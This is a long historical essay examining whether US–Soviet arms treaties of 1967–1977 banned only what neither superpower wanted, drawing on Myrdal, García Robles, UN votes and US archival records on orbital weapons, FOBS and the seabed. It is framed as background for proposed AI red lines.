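# The charge that US–Soviet arms treaties banned only what neither side wanted, and whether it applies to AI red lines

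## The charge, the people who made it and the treaties it was aimed at

The United States and the Soviet Union largely settled between themselves the texts of five arms treaties that opened for signature between 1967 and 1977. The treaties concern nuclear weapons in space, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, biological weapons, and the manipulation of weather and other natural processes in war. Most governments voted for them at the United Nations, but delegates from Sweden, Mexico, Argentina and other states objected that the superpowers had given up only what neither wanted. The objection is relevant again because researchers and officials are proposing red lines for artificial intelligence, meaning absolute limits on what AI systems may do or how people may build or use them. The states best placed to draft such limits are the ones that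 lead the field.

The treaty that Washington and Moscow signed in 1971 to forbid nuclear weapons on the seabed is a plain example. By the late 1960s both superpowers carried nuclear missiles in submarines, which can move and hide, unlike launchers fixed to the ocean floor. The treaty does not restrict submarines passing above the seabed. A critic could say that the two sides had renounced something with little attraction, that the treaty made every other military use of the seabed look acceptable, and that diplomats worked on it for months when they should have been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests.

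Any of those complaints could be true while the others are false. The *emptiness claim* is that a treaty forbids only what neither drafter wanted to do. Whether it is true depends on what each government was planning when it signed, as shown by its weapons programmes, its budgets and the advice of its military staff. The claim is false if either government had to drop a project or give up an option that its generals were asking to keep, and true otherwise. Timing complicates this test, because a government may have no plans for a weapon simply because nobody can build it yet. A ban signed at that point will look empty at the time but may still bind twenty years later.

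The *permission claim* is that by banning a narrow class of acts, a treaty makes the remaining acts look lawful or acceptable. Confirming it requires evidence that a government, a court or a military lawyer later cited the treaty as authority for something it didn't ban. Evidence that states kept doing those things isn't enough, since they were mostly doing them before the treaty.

The *diversion claim* holds that work on the narrow treaty used up time and attention that should have gone to more important ones, above all a complete nuclear test ban. The evidence for this is what happened to the test ban talks. The claim is strong if negotiators had a test ban within reach and dropped it to talk about the seabed, but weak if the test ban was stalled for other reasons, because the seabed talks would then have mostly used time that was free anyway.

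### From private talks to the General Assembly

Most of these treaties began as a joint draft, which Washington and Moscow agreed on privately and then submitted to the Geneva disarmament committee as one document or as two identical ones. The committee also began with a joint text. In late 1961 the American delegate Adlai Stevenson announced in New York that the two countries' delegations had prepared a resolution on a new disarmament negotiating body, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the meeting. That body, the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, started work in March 1962 and became the larger Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in 1969. The two superpowers jointly chaired both, according to *Conference on Disarmament*, a guide by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will.

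The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed the usual sequence. The United States tabled a text on 17 August 1965, and the Soviet Union tabled a different one on 24 September. The two then negotiated privately, and on 24 August 1967, as co-chairs, they put new, identical drafts before the committee. These dates come from the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's *Draft of the Report of the Committee of 18 Nations* (1968). The American side supplied that draft, so one of the co-chairs was also drafting the committee's account of its own work. The convention on environmental warfare also began with the two governments. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a history by the UN's disarmament office, traces it to bilateral talks that they agreed to hold in July 1974.

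Other members could speak, circulate working papers and propose amendments. They could not outvote anybody, because the committee worked by general agreement, and in practice a change entered the text only when both co-chairs accepted it. Their only leverage was that the superpowers wanted many signatures and a respectable vote. This gave them some influence, and in 1969 the UN General Assembly sent the seabed text back to Geneva for more work. But there was very little room to change a treaty once it reached the full Assembly. The Assembly's *96th Plenary Meeting* (1976), for example, records the vote on the environmental convention. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, had considered eighteen disarmament items together over about a month. The plenary decided not to discuss the committee's reports and went straight to the votes. A delegation that disliked one article could only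 support the whole treaty, oppose it or abstain.

Alva Myrdal, who sat across from the co-chairs for more than a decade, described them as either impenetrable or cautiously moving towards each other by trial and error. She called the smaller powers' chances of a real give and take "weak, indeed". The joint chairmanship lasted until 1978, when a paper at the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament welcomed plans for a new committee that would decide by consensus and rotate its chair among all members.

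### Myrdal's lecture and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Myrdal headed Swedish disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973 and was the country's chief negotiator in Geneva. In October 1967, some two months after the identical non-proliferation drafts appeared, she took her objections to audiences in Warsaw, Belgrade and Zagreb. Myrdal (1967), in *New Roads to Disarmament*, argued that the most one could hope for in the near future was a set of "freezes", and counted four of them:

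- a non-proliferation treaty, which would freeze the number of states with nuclear weapons;
- a complete test ban, which would freeze the quality of those weapons by stopping the experiments that new designs need;
- a cut-off in the production of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that bombs require), which would freeze their quantity;
- limits on missiles and on anti-missile defences.

Unlike a test ban, a cut-off or missile limits, the non-proliferation treaty did not require the superpowers to renounce anything, and it was the only item on the list that they were actively promoting. Myrdal expected a test ban to release tens of thousands of experts, technicians and researchers from weapons work, but she expected the non-proliferation treaty to save only what countries without the bomb might otherwise have spent on getting one.

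The lecture proposed a different order. States would first conclude a simple "non-dissemination" treaty, in which nuclear powers promised not to hand over control of their weapons and everyone else promised not to receive it. This treaty would not yet settle whether a country could build its own bomb. A test ban or a cut-off in the production of fissile material, preferably negotiated at the same time, would then close that gap, because a country subject to either could not easily start an arsenal. This route was attractive because the rules that stopped a newcomer would also stop the superpowers from improving or enlarging their arsenals. Myrdal reported that the countries closest to a bomb were less reluctant to sign such agreements.

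She made a special plea for the test ban. Both sides already owned more warheads than they could use, so they were now competing to build better ones, which depended on testing. Members of the United Nations had condemned further tests, yet the tests were growing in number and yield. She also considered the ban the measure technically most ready for agreement. She put an early form of the diversion claim directly to the co-chairs, saying she could not understand their "single-minded preoccupation" with non-proliferation, nor why they had spent nine months in closed consultations with their European allies.

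Myrdal also made the permission claim in the lecture, though on weaker evidence. She feared that the treaty would leave the superpowers "unhampered" and tempt them into a new phase of the arms race, and she suggested that their recent decisions to deploy anti-missile systems might be a first use of that freedom. But nobody had signed the treaty yet, and a few pages later she said the American motive for a limited system was a perceived threat from China. She also did not regard every early ban as worthless. She doubted that the Outer Space Treaty counted as disarmament, but praised it as one of the few cases in which governments had acted early enough to change a technology's course.

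After the Second World War, Sweden's defence research agency studied the possibility of a Swedish bomb, and in 1955 it concluded that the country would have the plutonium to make one. According to Jonter and Rosengren, in *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War*, the government worked for an international agreement until 1968 while keeping the nuclear option in case that failed. Myrdal called it a non sequitur to infer that other countries wanted nuclear weapons from a demand that the nuclear powers accept restraint. Her logic was correct, but the inference was less far-fetched for Sweden in 1967 than she allowed, because the government was still keeping its nuclear option.

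This history also explains why the complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unlike the other treaties, was that it was unequal. For Sweden, the treaty had real content. Jonter and Rosengren put the number of potential nuclear states at the time of signing at between fifteen and twenty, and the treaty closed an option that some of them were seriously considering. The superpowers, which drafted it, promised only not to pass on nuclear weapons or help others make them, and kept their own arsenals, laboratories and test sites. Myrdal had already raised the objection in 1966. If there was to be an eleventh commandment against carrying nuclear weapons, she asked, "why should it only be valid for some?" The Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order*, an essay by historians on the lecture, quotes the remark and describes the package that Sweden kept proposing in return, which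 combined the treaty with a test ban and a cut-off.

The nonaligned states got Article VI, under which the parties undertake to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. Sweden was among its main advocates, so the smaller members did change the text. The Wilson Center essay says the nuclear powers have since ignored this commitment, but it calls the non-proliferation side of the treaty fairly successful. Myrdal's lecture was more pessimistic about non-proliferation. She had called a non-proliferation pledge "ineffective" and said it was a riddle why the great powers gave it priority. She partly answered the riddle herself, noting that the Soviet Union wanted to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany and that the 1967 Arab–Israeli war had frightened both capitals. The pledge appears to have done more than she expected. Besides the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognised, Jonter and Rosengren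 count four states with such weapons today (India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan), which is well short of fifteen or twenty. It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the treaty, but Sweden ended its double track by signing it in August 1968.

### The book and its reviewers

By 1976 Myrdal had turned the complaint into a general theory. *The Game of Disarmament: How the United States and Russia Run the Arms Race* argues that the superpowers were playing together against everybody else, adopting half-measures that gave an impression of progress while their competition in weapons continued. Mary Kaldor, a peace researcher whose first boss was Myrdal, explained the title in the lecture *The relevance of Alva Myrdal to our current conundrum* (2026). She said that disarmament was a game for the superpowers but deadly real for everyone else. Her favourite of Myrdal's metaphors was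 two Vikings bound together by a belt and destined to fight a duel. On this view the arms race was a joint enterprise, and the treaties were part of it. Myrdal included SALT I, the 1972 agreement on strategic missiles, which she called "a mutually agreed continuation of the arms race".

About two-thirds of *The Game of Disarmament* sets out what to do instead, including a unilateral American gesture of restraint, binding limits on nuclear weapons and serious efforts to abolish chemical and biological ones. Kirkus Reviews found the book provocative but complained that it alludes to the terms of arms treaties without explaining them. This is a substantial gap, because the book's case depends on what treaties leave out.

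The political scientist Joseph Kruzel judged *The Game of Disarmament* more harshly in *Slavic Review*. He described it as a tale of unrelieved American and Soviet treachery in which Myrdal admitted no doubts or dilemmas. Kruzel argued that arms control does involve dilemmas, because a policy that makes war less likely may also make it more destructive, and a government has to choose between a tiny chance of catastrophe and a larger chance of something survivable. He also thought Myrdal had nearly set aside the contrast between Soviet secrecy and American openness, which he considered perhaps the biggest influence on how much the two countries could agree on.

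That last objection supplies another reason for narrow treaties. Two governments that want to disarm but cannot inspect each other will tend to agree first on bans where cheating would bring little advantage, and those are likely to be bans on weapons that neither side much values. Cynical governments might produce an identical text. A treaty can therefore be empty without any conspiracy behind it, so proof that it is empty would not establish Myrdal's account of the motive. Kruzel did accept one part of her programme, writing that the nonaligned states had deferred to the superpowers for too long on questions that affected their own security just as much.

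### García Robles and the votes

The other diplomat most closely associated with the charge was Alfonso García Robles of Mexico, who shared the 1982 Nobel Peace Prize with Myrdal. He had led the negotiations for the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America and which Myrdal singled out in her lecture as pioneering work. He later represented Mexico in Geneva, and he was foreign minister for most of 1976, the year Mexico fought the wording of the environmental convention. Unlike Sweden, Mexico could draw on its own experience of a treaty that middle-sized states had negotiated for themselves, and ask why the superpowers' drafts gave up so much less.

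The table lists the treaties the critics had in mind, with votes given in the order for, against, abstaining. Unlike the others, the Outer Space Treaty began as separate American and Soviet drafts and went through the UN's committee on outer space rather than through Geneva.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | What it bans | What it leaves out | General Assembly vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | January 1967 | Nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons in orbit, on celestial bodies or otherwise stationed in space | Missiles that cross space on the way to a target; conventional weapons in orbit | No vote taken, 19 December 1966 |
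| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | Passing on nuclear weapons; acquiring them, for states that have none | The existing arsenals, and their testing and enlargement | 95–4–21, 12 June 1968 |
| Seabed Treaty | February 1971 | Nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons fixed to the seabed outside a coastal zone | Submarines; conventional weapons and listening devices on the seabed | 104–2–2, 7 December 1970 |
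| Biological Weapons Convention | April 1972 | Developing, making and keeping biological and toxin weapons | Chemical weapons | 110–0–1, 16 December 1971 |
| Environmental Modification Convention | May 1977 | Hostile use of environmental techniques with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | Effects below that threshold; research and development | 96–8–30, 10 December 1976 |

The critics split when the non-proliferation treaty came to a vote. In the roll call for the UN General Assembly's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), Sweden and Mexico voted in favour, Argentina, Brazil, India and France abstained, and only Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. Of the eight nonaligned members of the Geneva committee, five supported the treaty that their delegates had spent a year criticising, and Brazil, Burma and India abstained. Two years later almost every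 state accepted the seabed treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons* (1970) drew opposition only from El Salvador and Peru, with abstentions from Ecuador and France. The biological convention passed with a single abstention, according to the United Nations' list of resolutions for 1971, and the outer space treaty was adopted without a vote, according to the list for 1966.

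The environmental convention broke the pattern, with more than a quarter of participating states voting no or abstaining, compared with fewer than one in twenty-five for the seabed text. The roll call for the UN General Assembly's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1976) shows that Mexico and Sweden, the countries of the two future Nobel laureates, took opposite sides. Mexico was one of the eight states that voted no, while Sweden and India voted yes and Argentina abstained.

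These totals are limited evidence about the emptiness claim. A government gives up nothing by voting for a treaty that forbids nothing it wants, so an empty treaty could win a large majority as easily as a valuable one. The no votes are a little more informative. A critic who thought a treaty was merely empty could still sign it. Voting against it makes more sense for a government that expects the treaty to do harm, which fits the permission claim.

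The records are more useful on the charge of diversion, because the Assembly often voted on the displaced subject the same day. At the meeting that approved the biological convention in December 1971, it also passed three resolutions urging an end to nuclear tests, with between 21 and 38 abstentions each. At the meeting that approved the environmental convention, it passed a resolution calling for a comprehensive test ban by 105 votes to 2, with 27 abstentions. That resolution won nine more votes than the convention, which the superpowers had written. The plenary record lists the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain among those that abstained on the test ban.

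This shows a gap in priorities, but it does not show that the narrow treaties caused the test ban to fail, and what happened next suggests that they did not. In 1977, with the environmental convention finished, President Carter opened negotiations on a full ban with the Soviet Union and Britain. A former chief scientific adviser to the British government described them in The New York Review of Books at the end of the 1980s, and thought many readers would see the long history of test-ban talks as fully justifying Myrdal's charge. On his account, the American team included representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who opposed their own president's aim, and a British defence scientist coordinated delaying tactics with like-minded American officials. He wrote that there was enough resistance inside the Western delegations to make any Soviet objection irrelevant. Progress stopped in 1979,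 and the talks lapsed under President Reagan. The weapons laboratories and military staffs who blocked the ban would presumably have done so even if negotiators in Geneva had not spent two years on the environmental convention. Their resistance fits the emptiness claim rather better than the diversion claim, since it suggests that the superpowers stopped signing treaties at about the point where they would have had to give something up.

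## The 1967 Outer Space Treaty and its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit

Newspapers called the Outer Space Treaty empty almost as soon as it existed. The Chicago Tribune remarked that no wars of liberation were brewing on Jupiter, and The New York Times thought the treaty's benefits were more psychological than practical. The historian Stephen Buono collects these reactions in *A Celestial Magna Carta* (2025) and reports that the most common complaint was that the negotiators had forbidden things neither superpower wanted to do. The complaint is easy to believe about military bases on the Moon but harder to judge for nuclear weapons in orbit, because the Soviet Union was testing something very close to one in the week its ambassador signed the treaty.

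### What Article IV forbids and leaves free

The treaty's main arms control rules are in Article IV. In its first paragraph, as reproduced by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the parties undertake not to place in orbit "any objects carrying nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction". They also undertake not to install such weapons on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other manner, wording that the seabed treaty later adapted.

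The article bans only placing, installing or stationing a weapon in space, all of which mean leaving it there. A country can therefore design, build and store an orbital bomb on the ground without breaking the treaty. A ballistic missile passes through space and comes down within the hour, and the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* confirms that the treaty allows this even when the missile carries a nuclear warhead. The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction, but the term usually means nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so the ban does not cover lasers, guns or ordinary explosives in orbit. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, in *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred the term to "nuclear weapons" when officials discussed an earlier version of the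 ban in 1963.

The second paragraph reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It forbids military bases, installations, fortifications, weapons tests and manoeuvres there, but allows soldiers to take part in research. The United Nations record shows that on 3 August 1966 the Soviet delegate accepted military personnel on the Moon but refused military equipment, even for science. A United Nations draft from that month has the wording on installations and equipment in square brackets because the two sides had not agreed on it. The final text forbids the installations but permits any equipment needed for peaceful exploration.

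The first paragraph covers only one class of weapon, but applies everywhere in space. The second covers nearly every military activity, but only on celestial bodies, so the first alone applies to Earth orbit, where almost all military space activity takes place. *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 study on the Space Studies Institute's site, read the peaceful-purposes clause as presumably excluding both Earth orbit and space itself. The clause does not restrict spy satellites, military communications, conventional weapons or anti-satellite weapons there. According to the Arms Control Association, some analysts think the treaty bans every kind of weapon in space because it mentions peaceful purposes so often. Governments have not acted on that reading. In Buono's account, the treaty did little to slow work on anti-satellite and particle-beam weapons in the 1970s and 1980s.

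### The demand to reserve all of space for peaceful purposes

Several delegations noticed the gap during the negotiations, which took place in the 28-member legal subcommittee of the UN's outer space committee. On 4 August 1966 the Indian delegate, Krishna Rao, told the subcommittee that the whole treaty would be meaningless unless it reserved outer space exclusively for peaceful purposes. India wanted the ban on bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres to apply everywhere in space, not only on the Moon.

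The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting* (1966) reports Krishna Rao's argument that this article omitted the phrase "outer space, including the moon and other celestial bodies", which the rest of the treaty used. A reader could infer that the omission was deliberate and that the treaty gave "legal licence" for non-peaceful uses of space. In India's view, customary law already prohibited such uses. This is a strong form of the permission claim, because if India was right about customary law, the treaty would leave the world worse off than having no treaty.

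Austria, Japan, Brazil, Mexico and Iran all asked for the same extension that afternoon. Brazil said that leaving out space itself ran counter to the UN's entire approach to the subject. Iran offered replacement wording. Mexico congratulated the nuclear powers on accepting the ban on orbital weapons, then said it hoped they would widen the second paragraph. Hungary, a Soviet ally, also endorsed India's remarks, while accusing the United States of inconsistency. Australia, however, considered the demilitarisation of the Moon a milestone in itself.

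Neither superpower replied to India at that meeting, and the sentence went into the treaty unchanged. The American reasoning is still fairly clear from a policy President Kennedy set in 1962. Buono explains in *The Cosmic Bomb* (2025) that Kennedy told officials to argue that the line between peaceful and aggressive uses of space was different from the line between civilian and military ones. On this view, a spy satellite is military but peaceful, while a bomb in orbit is aggressive. Moscow had long called satellite reconnaissance a violation of sovereignty, but it dropped the objection in 1963, when its own spy satellites were becoming useful. By 1966 both drafters therefore had something to lose from India's amendment, which would have given any government that objected to being photographed from orbit a legal argument against it.

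That reason is self-interested but reasonable. The same satellites let each side count the other's missiles, and later agreements on missile numbers would have been very hard to verify without them. A complete ban on military uses of space would have ended this stabilising activity along with the threatening ones.

The smaller states did better when they could exploit a disagreement between the superpowers, and there was none over military satellites. The Soviet Union wanted any country that hosted a satellite-tracking station for one party to offer the same facilities to all. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which had tracking agreements with the United States, objected, and the Soviet Union eventually gave way. Brazil also succeeded in moving the promise that exploration would benefit all countries from the preamble into the first article, where it would have legal force.

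India's prediction about how people would read the clause was largely correct. Gopalakrishnan, Murthi and Prasad (2008), all three from India's space programme, wrote that the carefully chosen wording of Article IV allowed "peaceful" to be read as "non-aggressive", and so permitted certain military uses. But Washington had adopted that reading five years before the treaty, so the treaty only confirmed it. Testimony by General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, came closer to supporting the critics' charge. According to Buono, Wheeler told the Senate in 1967 that American military space activity would probably double under the treaty, since the country would need more reconnaissance to check compliance and more anti-satellite research to counter the weapons that were still legal. Wheeler treated the treaty as a reason for more military work, which he did not need it to permit.

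### What bombs in orbit were worth to the American military

Most of the American papers up to about 1962 support the charge that the ban was empty. In 1955 the National Security Council judged that satellites would always be a poor choice for attacking targets on Earth. In 1958 the deputy secretary of defense, Donald Quarles, forbade the Air Force to include orbital bombardment in its plans. According to a 1962 intelligence estimate, a bomb in orbit would compare badly with an ordinary missile on accuracy, reaction time, choice of targets and vulnerability to attack until the end of the decade. The estimate added that the Soviet Union might still put one up for propaganda, though its military effectiveness would be minimal.

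Senior Air Force officers disagreed. In 1958, Generals Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt argued for research on the weapon. The Air Force later commissioned studies such as *Earth Satellite Weapon System*, but none of this work got past the design stage. Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of deterrence, thought people had rejected the weapon without considering its merits, and that a few bombs in orbit might make a Soviet surprise attack less tempting.

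Canada, not either superpower, proposed the ban. Its foreign minister, Howard Green, raised the idea in Geneva in the spring of 1962 without consulting Washington. Kennedy's advisers unanimously opposed it, largely because nobody could verify it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), they reasoned that inspectors might find a warhead before launch, but the United States could not detect one already in orbit. Kennedy rejected their advice. In a July memo he asked whether the country had to insist on inspection for every subject, and ordered a study of what it could verify with its own systems.

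The Joint Chiefs still objected that a ban would hamper American military space programmes and set a precedent for arms control without inspection. They also thought that orbital weapons might soon become competitive with land- and submarine-based missiles as the technology improved, and that the Soviet Union could use the period of a ban to develop them secretly. Kennedy overruled them on 2 October 1962.

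The strict version of the emptiness claim narrowly fails for the United States, because the generals were asking to keep the option. Most of their objections were about cheating and precedent. Only their forecast about future technology concerned the weapon's value, and Kennedy could ignore it because he had nothing to cancel. The episode fits Kruzel's explanation of narrow treaties rather well, since Kennedy accepted a ban without inspection in an area where cheating seemed unlikely to matter much. Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense, later made nearly the same argument to the Senate. He admitted that the Soviet Union could orbit a few bombs undetected but said that so few would not be a significant threat.

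The United States also hedged. A policy paper published by the Office of the Historian, written from what it calls the perspective of 1963, recommends keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. In August 1963, Kennedy gave top priority to Program 437, a ground-launched anti-satellite weapon. At a meeting that October, the Joint Chiefs opposed accepting inspection under the ban, although they had complained a year earlier that it included none. The head of the arms control agency wanted a chance to review the arrangement and withdraw.

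Moscow was also reluctant. When American officials raised the ban on 17 October 1962, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviets replied that it would have to accompany the removal of American bases from Europe and Asia. Moscow changed its position only in September 1963. Mexico, which had tabled a draft treaty that June, then introduced a resolution calling on states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, and the UN adopted it by acclamation on 17 October 1963, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The first paragraph of Article IV mostly turned this resolution into binding law. By then the critics had a better case, since both governments had lived with the restriction for more than three years and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs was willing to testify for the treaty. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to none.

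The diversion claim is weak for this treaty. The subcommittee settled nine articles in fifteen meetings between 12 July and 4 August 1966, and Arthur Goldberg, the chief American negotiator, later recalled that the two sides had agreed on about 80 per cent from the start. The work also took place in a different committee from the one in Geneva responsible for negotiating a test ban.

### The fractional orbital bombardment system

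The Soviet Union is a harder test of the charge, because it had a real programme. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs 600 miles or more and comes down along a predictable arc. Soviet engineers wanted a rocket that would put its warhead into a low orbit, perhaps 125 miles up, and then fire a braking rocket to bring it down before it had circled the Earth. This design is called a fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS. The warhead could take the longer route and approach the United States from the south, while the American warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and England faced north.

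Three Soviet design teams worked on versions of a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) from 1961, and by 1965 the government had settled on a modified heavy missile. Time reported in 1967 that Washington had tracked eleven test launches since 17 September 1966. Buono dates the first fully successful test to 25 January 1967, two days before the treaty's signing ceremony. *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)* (Hughes, 1967), a State Department intelligence note, covered the weapon that August. At the time, the United States could not detect such an attack and did not expect to have a suitable satellite until 1970.

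Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, disclosed the programme on 3 November. He was not certain what the tests were for, but told reporters that FOBS was more likely than new re-entry vehicles for spacecraft, according to a transcript held by the LBJ Presidential Library. He argued that a weapon that did not complete a full orbit was not "in orbit" under Article IV, and said the test rockets had carried no nuclear warheads. *The FOBS of War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Moscow made the same argument about the incomplete orbit, and dates the first deployment to 1968.

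The point about the warheads is stronger, because a test rocket without a weapon of mass destruction cannot break the first paragraph, however far it flies. The full-orbit rule is more debatable, because a satellite is in orbit once it is moving fast enough to stay up, even if it has not yet completed a full circuit. Some officials at NASA and the State Department thought FOBS was a clear violation, but the White House preferred to treat it as an extension of the missile problem. Spurgeon Keeny, an adviser on the National Security Council staff, warned that vague accusations would degrade the treaty in the eyes of the world.

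The treatment of the Soviet FOBS programme is the best evidence for the claim that the ban was empty. FOBS was the only relevant programme that either drafter was pursuing, and both governments interpreted the treaty in a way that let it continue. Under their interpretation, the ban covered only weapons that stayed up for a full orbit or more, which neither side was building. That interpretation lasted, and an article in The Space Review suggests it may explain why the State Department, when it accused Russia of breaking another treaty with its new missiles, did not also allege a violation of Article IV, although one of the missiles descended from the FOBS rocket.

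The treaty may have had some effect on how the Soviet Union handled the weapon, but there is little evidence for it. The Soviet military stopped testing in 1971 and kept the warheads in separate storage until 1972, but this slowdown has two possible explanations that don't involve the treaty. A Russian military report from 1991 attributes it to the lack of an effective American missile defence, which meant that ordinary missiles could get through by the direct route. The southern route also offered less surprise once the United States had satellites that could detect a launch from anywhere.

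Some members of Congress and commentators demanded a weapon to match FOBS. One press article, which the CIA kept as *Calls for U.S. Counter-Weapon Intensify*, argued that cost-effectiveness was irrelevant because FOBS was a weapon of terror and not meant to be a better missile. The United States never built one, although McNamara's interpretation would have allowed it, which also suggests that the low official opinion of orbital bombing was sincere.

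### The alleged Russian anti-satellite weapon

All these assessments concerned bombs meant for targets on the ground, for which missiles are better suited. But a nuclear explosion in space can also damage satellites, as the United States discovered by accident in July 1962, when it exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion filled the surrounding space with high-energy electrons, which damaged at least six American, Soviet and British satellites. Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the test, soon started to fail as it flew through these electrons. Few satellites were in orbit in 1962, but there are now many thousands, and American forces depend on them heavily.

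Aerospace America reports that, according to American intelligence, Russia wants to put a nuclear bomb in orbit for this purpose. The allegation became public in February 2024, and President Putin denied it. On 24 April the United States and Japan put a resolution to the Security Council that reaffirmed the orbital ban and urged states not to develop nuclear weapons for orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Before the vote, Russia and China had proposed an amendment to cover all weapons in space, which failed with seven votes for and seven against. India had asked for a similar ban in 1966, but the Soviet Union declined to write it into the treaty.

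The call not to develop such weapons went further than Article IV, which bans only putting them in space. Russia could therefore have the alleged programme without having broken the treaty. American intelligence agencies repeated the allegation in their public threat assessment of March 2025. Buono wrote the same year that no nation had yet violated the article's ban on nuclear weapons.

If the allegation is correct, a ban that required almost no sacrifice in 1967 now forbids something that one of its drafters wants. The weapon has become attractive because Russia relies less on satellites than the United States does, so it would lose less from an explosion that disabled them indiscriminately. That reason had little to do with the arguments of the 1960s. McNamara's interpretation would not help Moscow, because a weapon that waits in orbit for a crisis would circle the Earth many times.

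The ban may still restrict countries less than it seems to. A warhead launched from the ground could do similar damage, and Article IV doesn't prevent a country from keeping one ready, as the United States did under Program 437. A warhead inside a satellite is also difficult to identify from a distance. A breach would be easier to prove after the weapon had gone off, but the treaty at least gives other governments a settled rule to cite before then. Russia could also legally withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice, as any party can. In 2024 it instead denied wanting the weapon, which suggests that openly rejecting the ban would have harmed Russia in some way.

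## The 1971 Seabed Treaty and its ban on nuclear weapons only

The superpowers started much further apart on the seabed than on weapons in orbit, where their first drafts had agreed on most points. On 18 March 1969 the Soviet Union presented a draft in Geneva that would have banned all military use of the ocean floor beyond 12 miles from the coast. The American draft of 22 May banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and only if they were fixed in place. The treaty that opened for signature in February 1971 is much closer to the American draft. Critics could therefore point to a wider ban that the Soviet Union had proposed, and American officials left a detailed record of how it was dropped.

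### The drafts of March and May 1969

Governments were at first interested in the seabed mostly for its resources, which they expected to exploit commercially. In August 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed reserving the seabed for peaceful purposes, and the UN set up a committee on the subject. The United States and the Soviet Union both argued that the military questions should be handled at the disarmament talks in Geneva, which they co-chaired.

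The words "peaceful purposes" caused the same dispute over the seabed as they had over space. In August 1968 an American delegate told the UN committee that the phrase did not rule out military activities in general. The delegate said the United States would negotiate a specific ban, and that military activities outside it would continue under the freedom of the seas. The statement appears in a study that Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, sent to the White House the following March. According to his *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*, a number of non-nuclear states wanted complete demilitarisation, and France had suggested that the seabed be "non-militarized".

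Adrian Fisher presented the American draft in Geneva. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting* (1969) gives his main argument against the Soviet draft. He considered total demilitarisation of the seabed "scarcely practical or attainable" because navies had used the sea for attack and defence almost since the beginning of history. This is a good reason not to restrict warships in the water above, but a weaker reason to allow military installations on the bottom, which a treaty could have banned without affecting any ship.

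### Submarine detection and the argument over inspection

Washington had sent its diplomats more specific instructions nine days earlier. The State Department's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969) gave an assurance that the ban would not affect "such vital on-going activities as surveillance or deployment of missile submarines". Surveillance mainly meant the lines of microphones that the US Navy had laid on the ocean floor to track Soviet submarines.

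The Soviet draft would have banned this equipment and opened every seabed installation to other parties that offered the same access in return. These terms would have burdened the two sides very unequally. In *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*, Ware (1969) forwarded a paper in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the United States had more military and commercial installations on the seabed than any other nation. They believed the Soviet Union had little or nothing there to inspect.

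The United States had spent two decades demanding inspection and hearing Soviet refusals, but in the seabed talks it wanted less inspection than the Soviet Union did. Ware told the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, that the Pentagon was abandoning its long-held view that every arms control agreement should include inspection, because nobody could carry out a meaningful inspection at great depth. The Joint Chiefs added that without a right of inspection in the treaty, the United States could more easily resist pressure to reveal where its underwater devices were and what they did. Keeny and Halperin, both on the National Security Council staff, wrote in *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* that the key issue was whether Washington wanted to be seen asking for less inspection than the Russians would accept.

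In public, American delegates said that entering a pressurised installation on the ocean floor would be dangerous and expensive, and might need equipment built for that one structure. This was true, and officials made the same arguments in their confidential telegrams, but the delegates did not mention the microphones in public.

The Soviet Union was as self-interested in its draft as the United States was. The Soviet draft would have taken away something that the Americans had and the Soviets lacked, so its breadth is not good evidence that Moscow wanted to disarm. The American exemption is still harder to defend than the one for spy satellites, because satellites do not threaten the missiles they count, while microphones help a navy find missile submarines and, in a war, sink them. A delegate who cared about stability could reasonably have wanted to ban the microphones, but nobody could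 have verified the ban without the access that Washington refused.

### How the two drafts became one

The Joint Chiefs opposed any seabed treaty, but their staff expected the president to overrule them, so they listed the terms that would do the least damage: a ban only on fixed weapons and fixed launchers, starting three miles from the coast, with no inspection. The May draft adopted the first two terms and, on inspection, offered only a right to observe.

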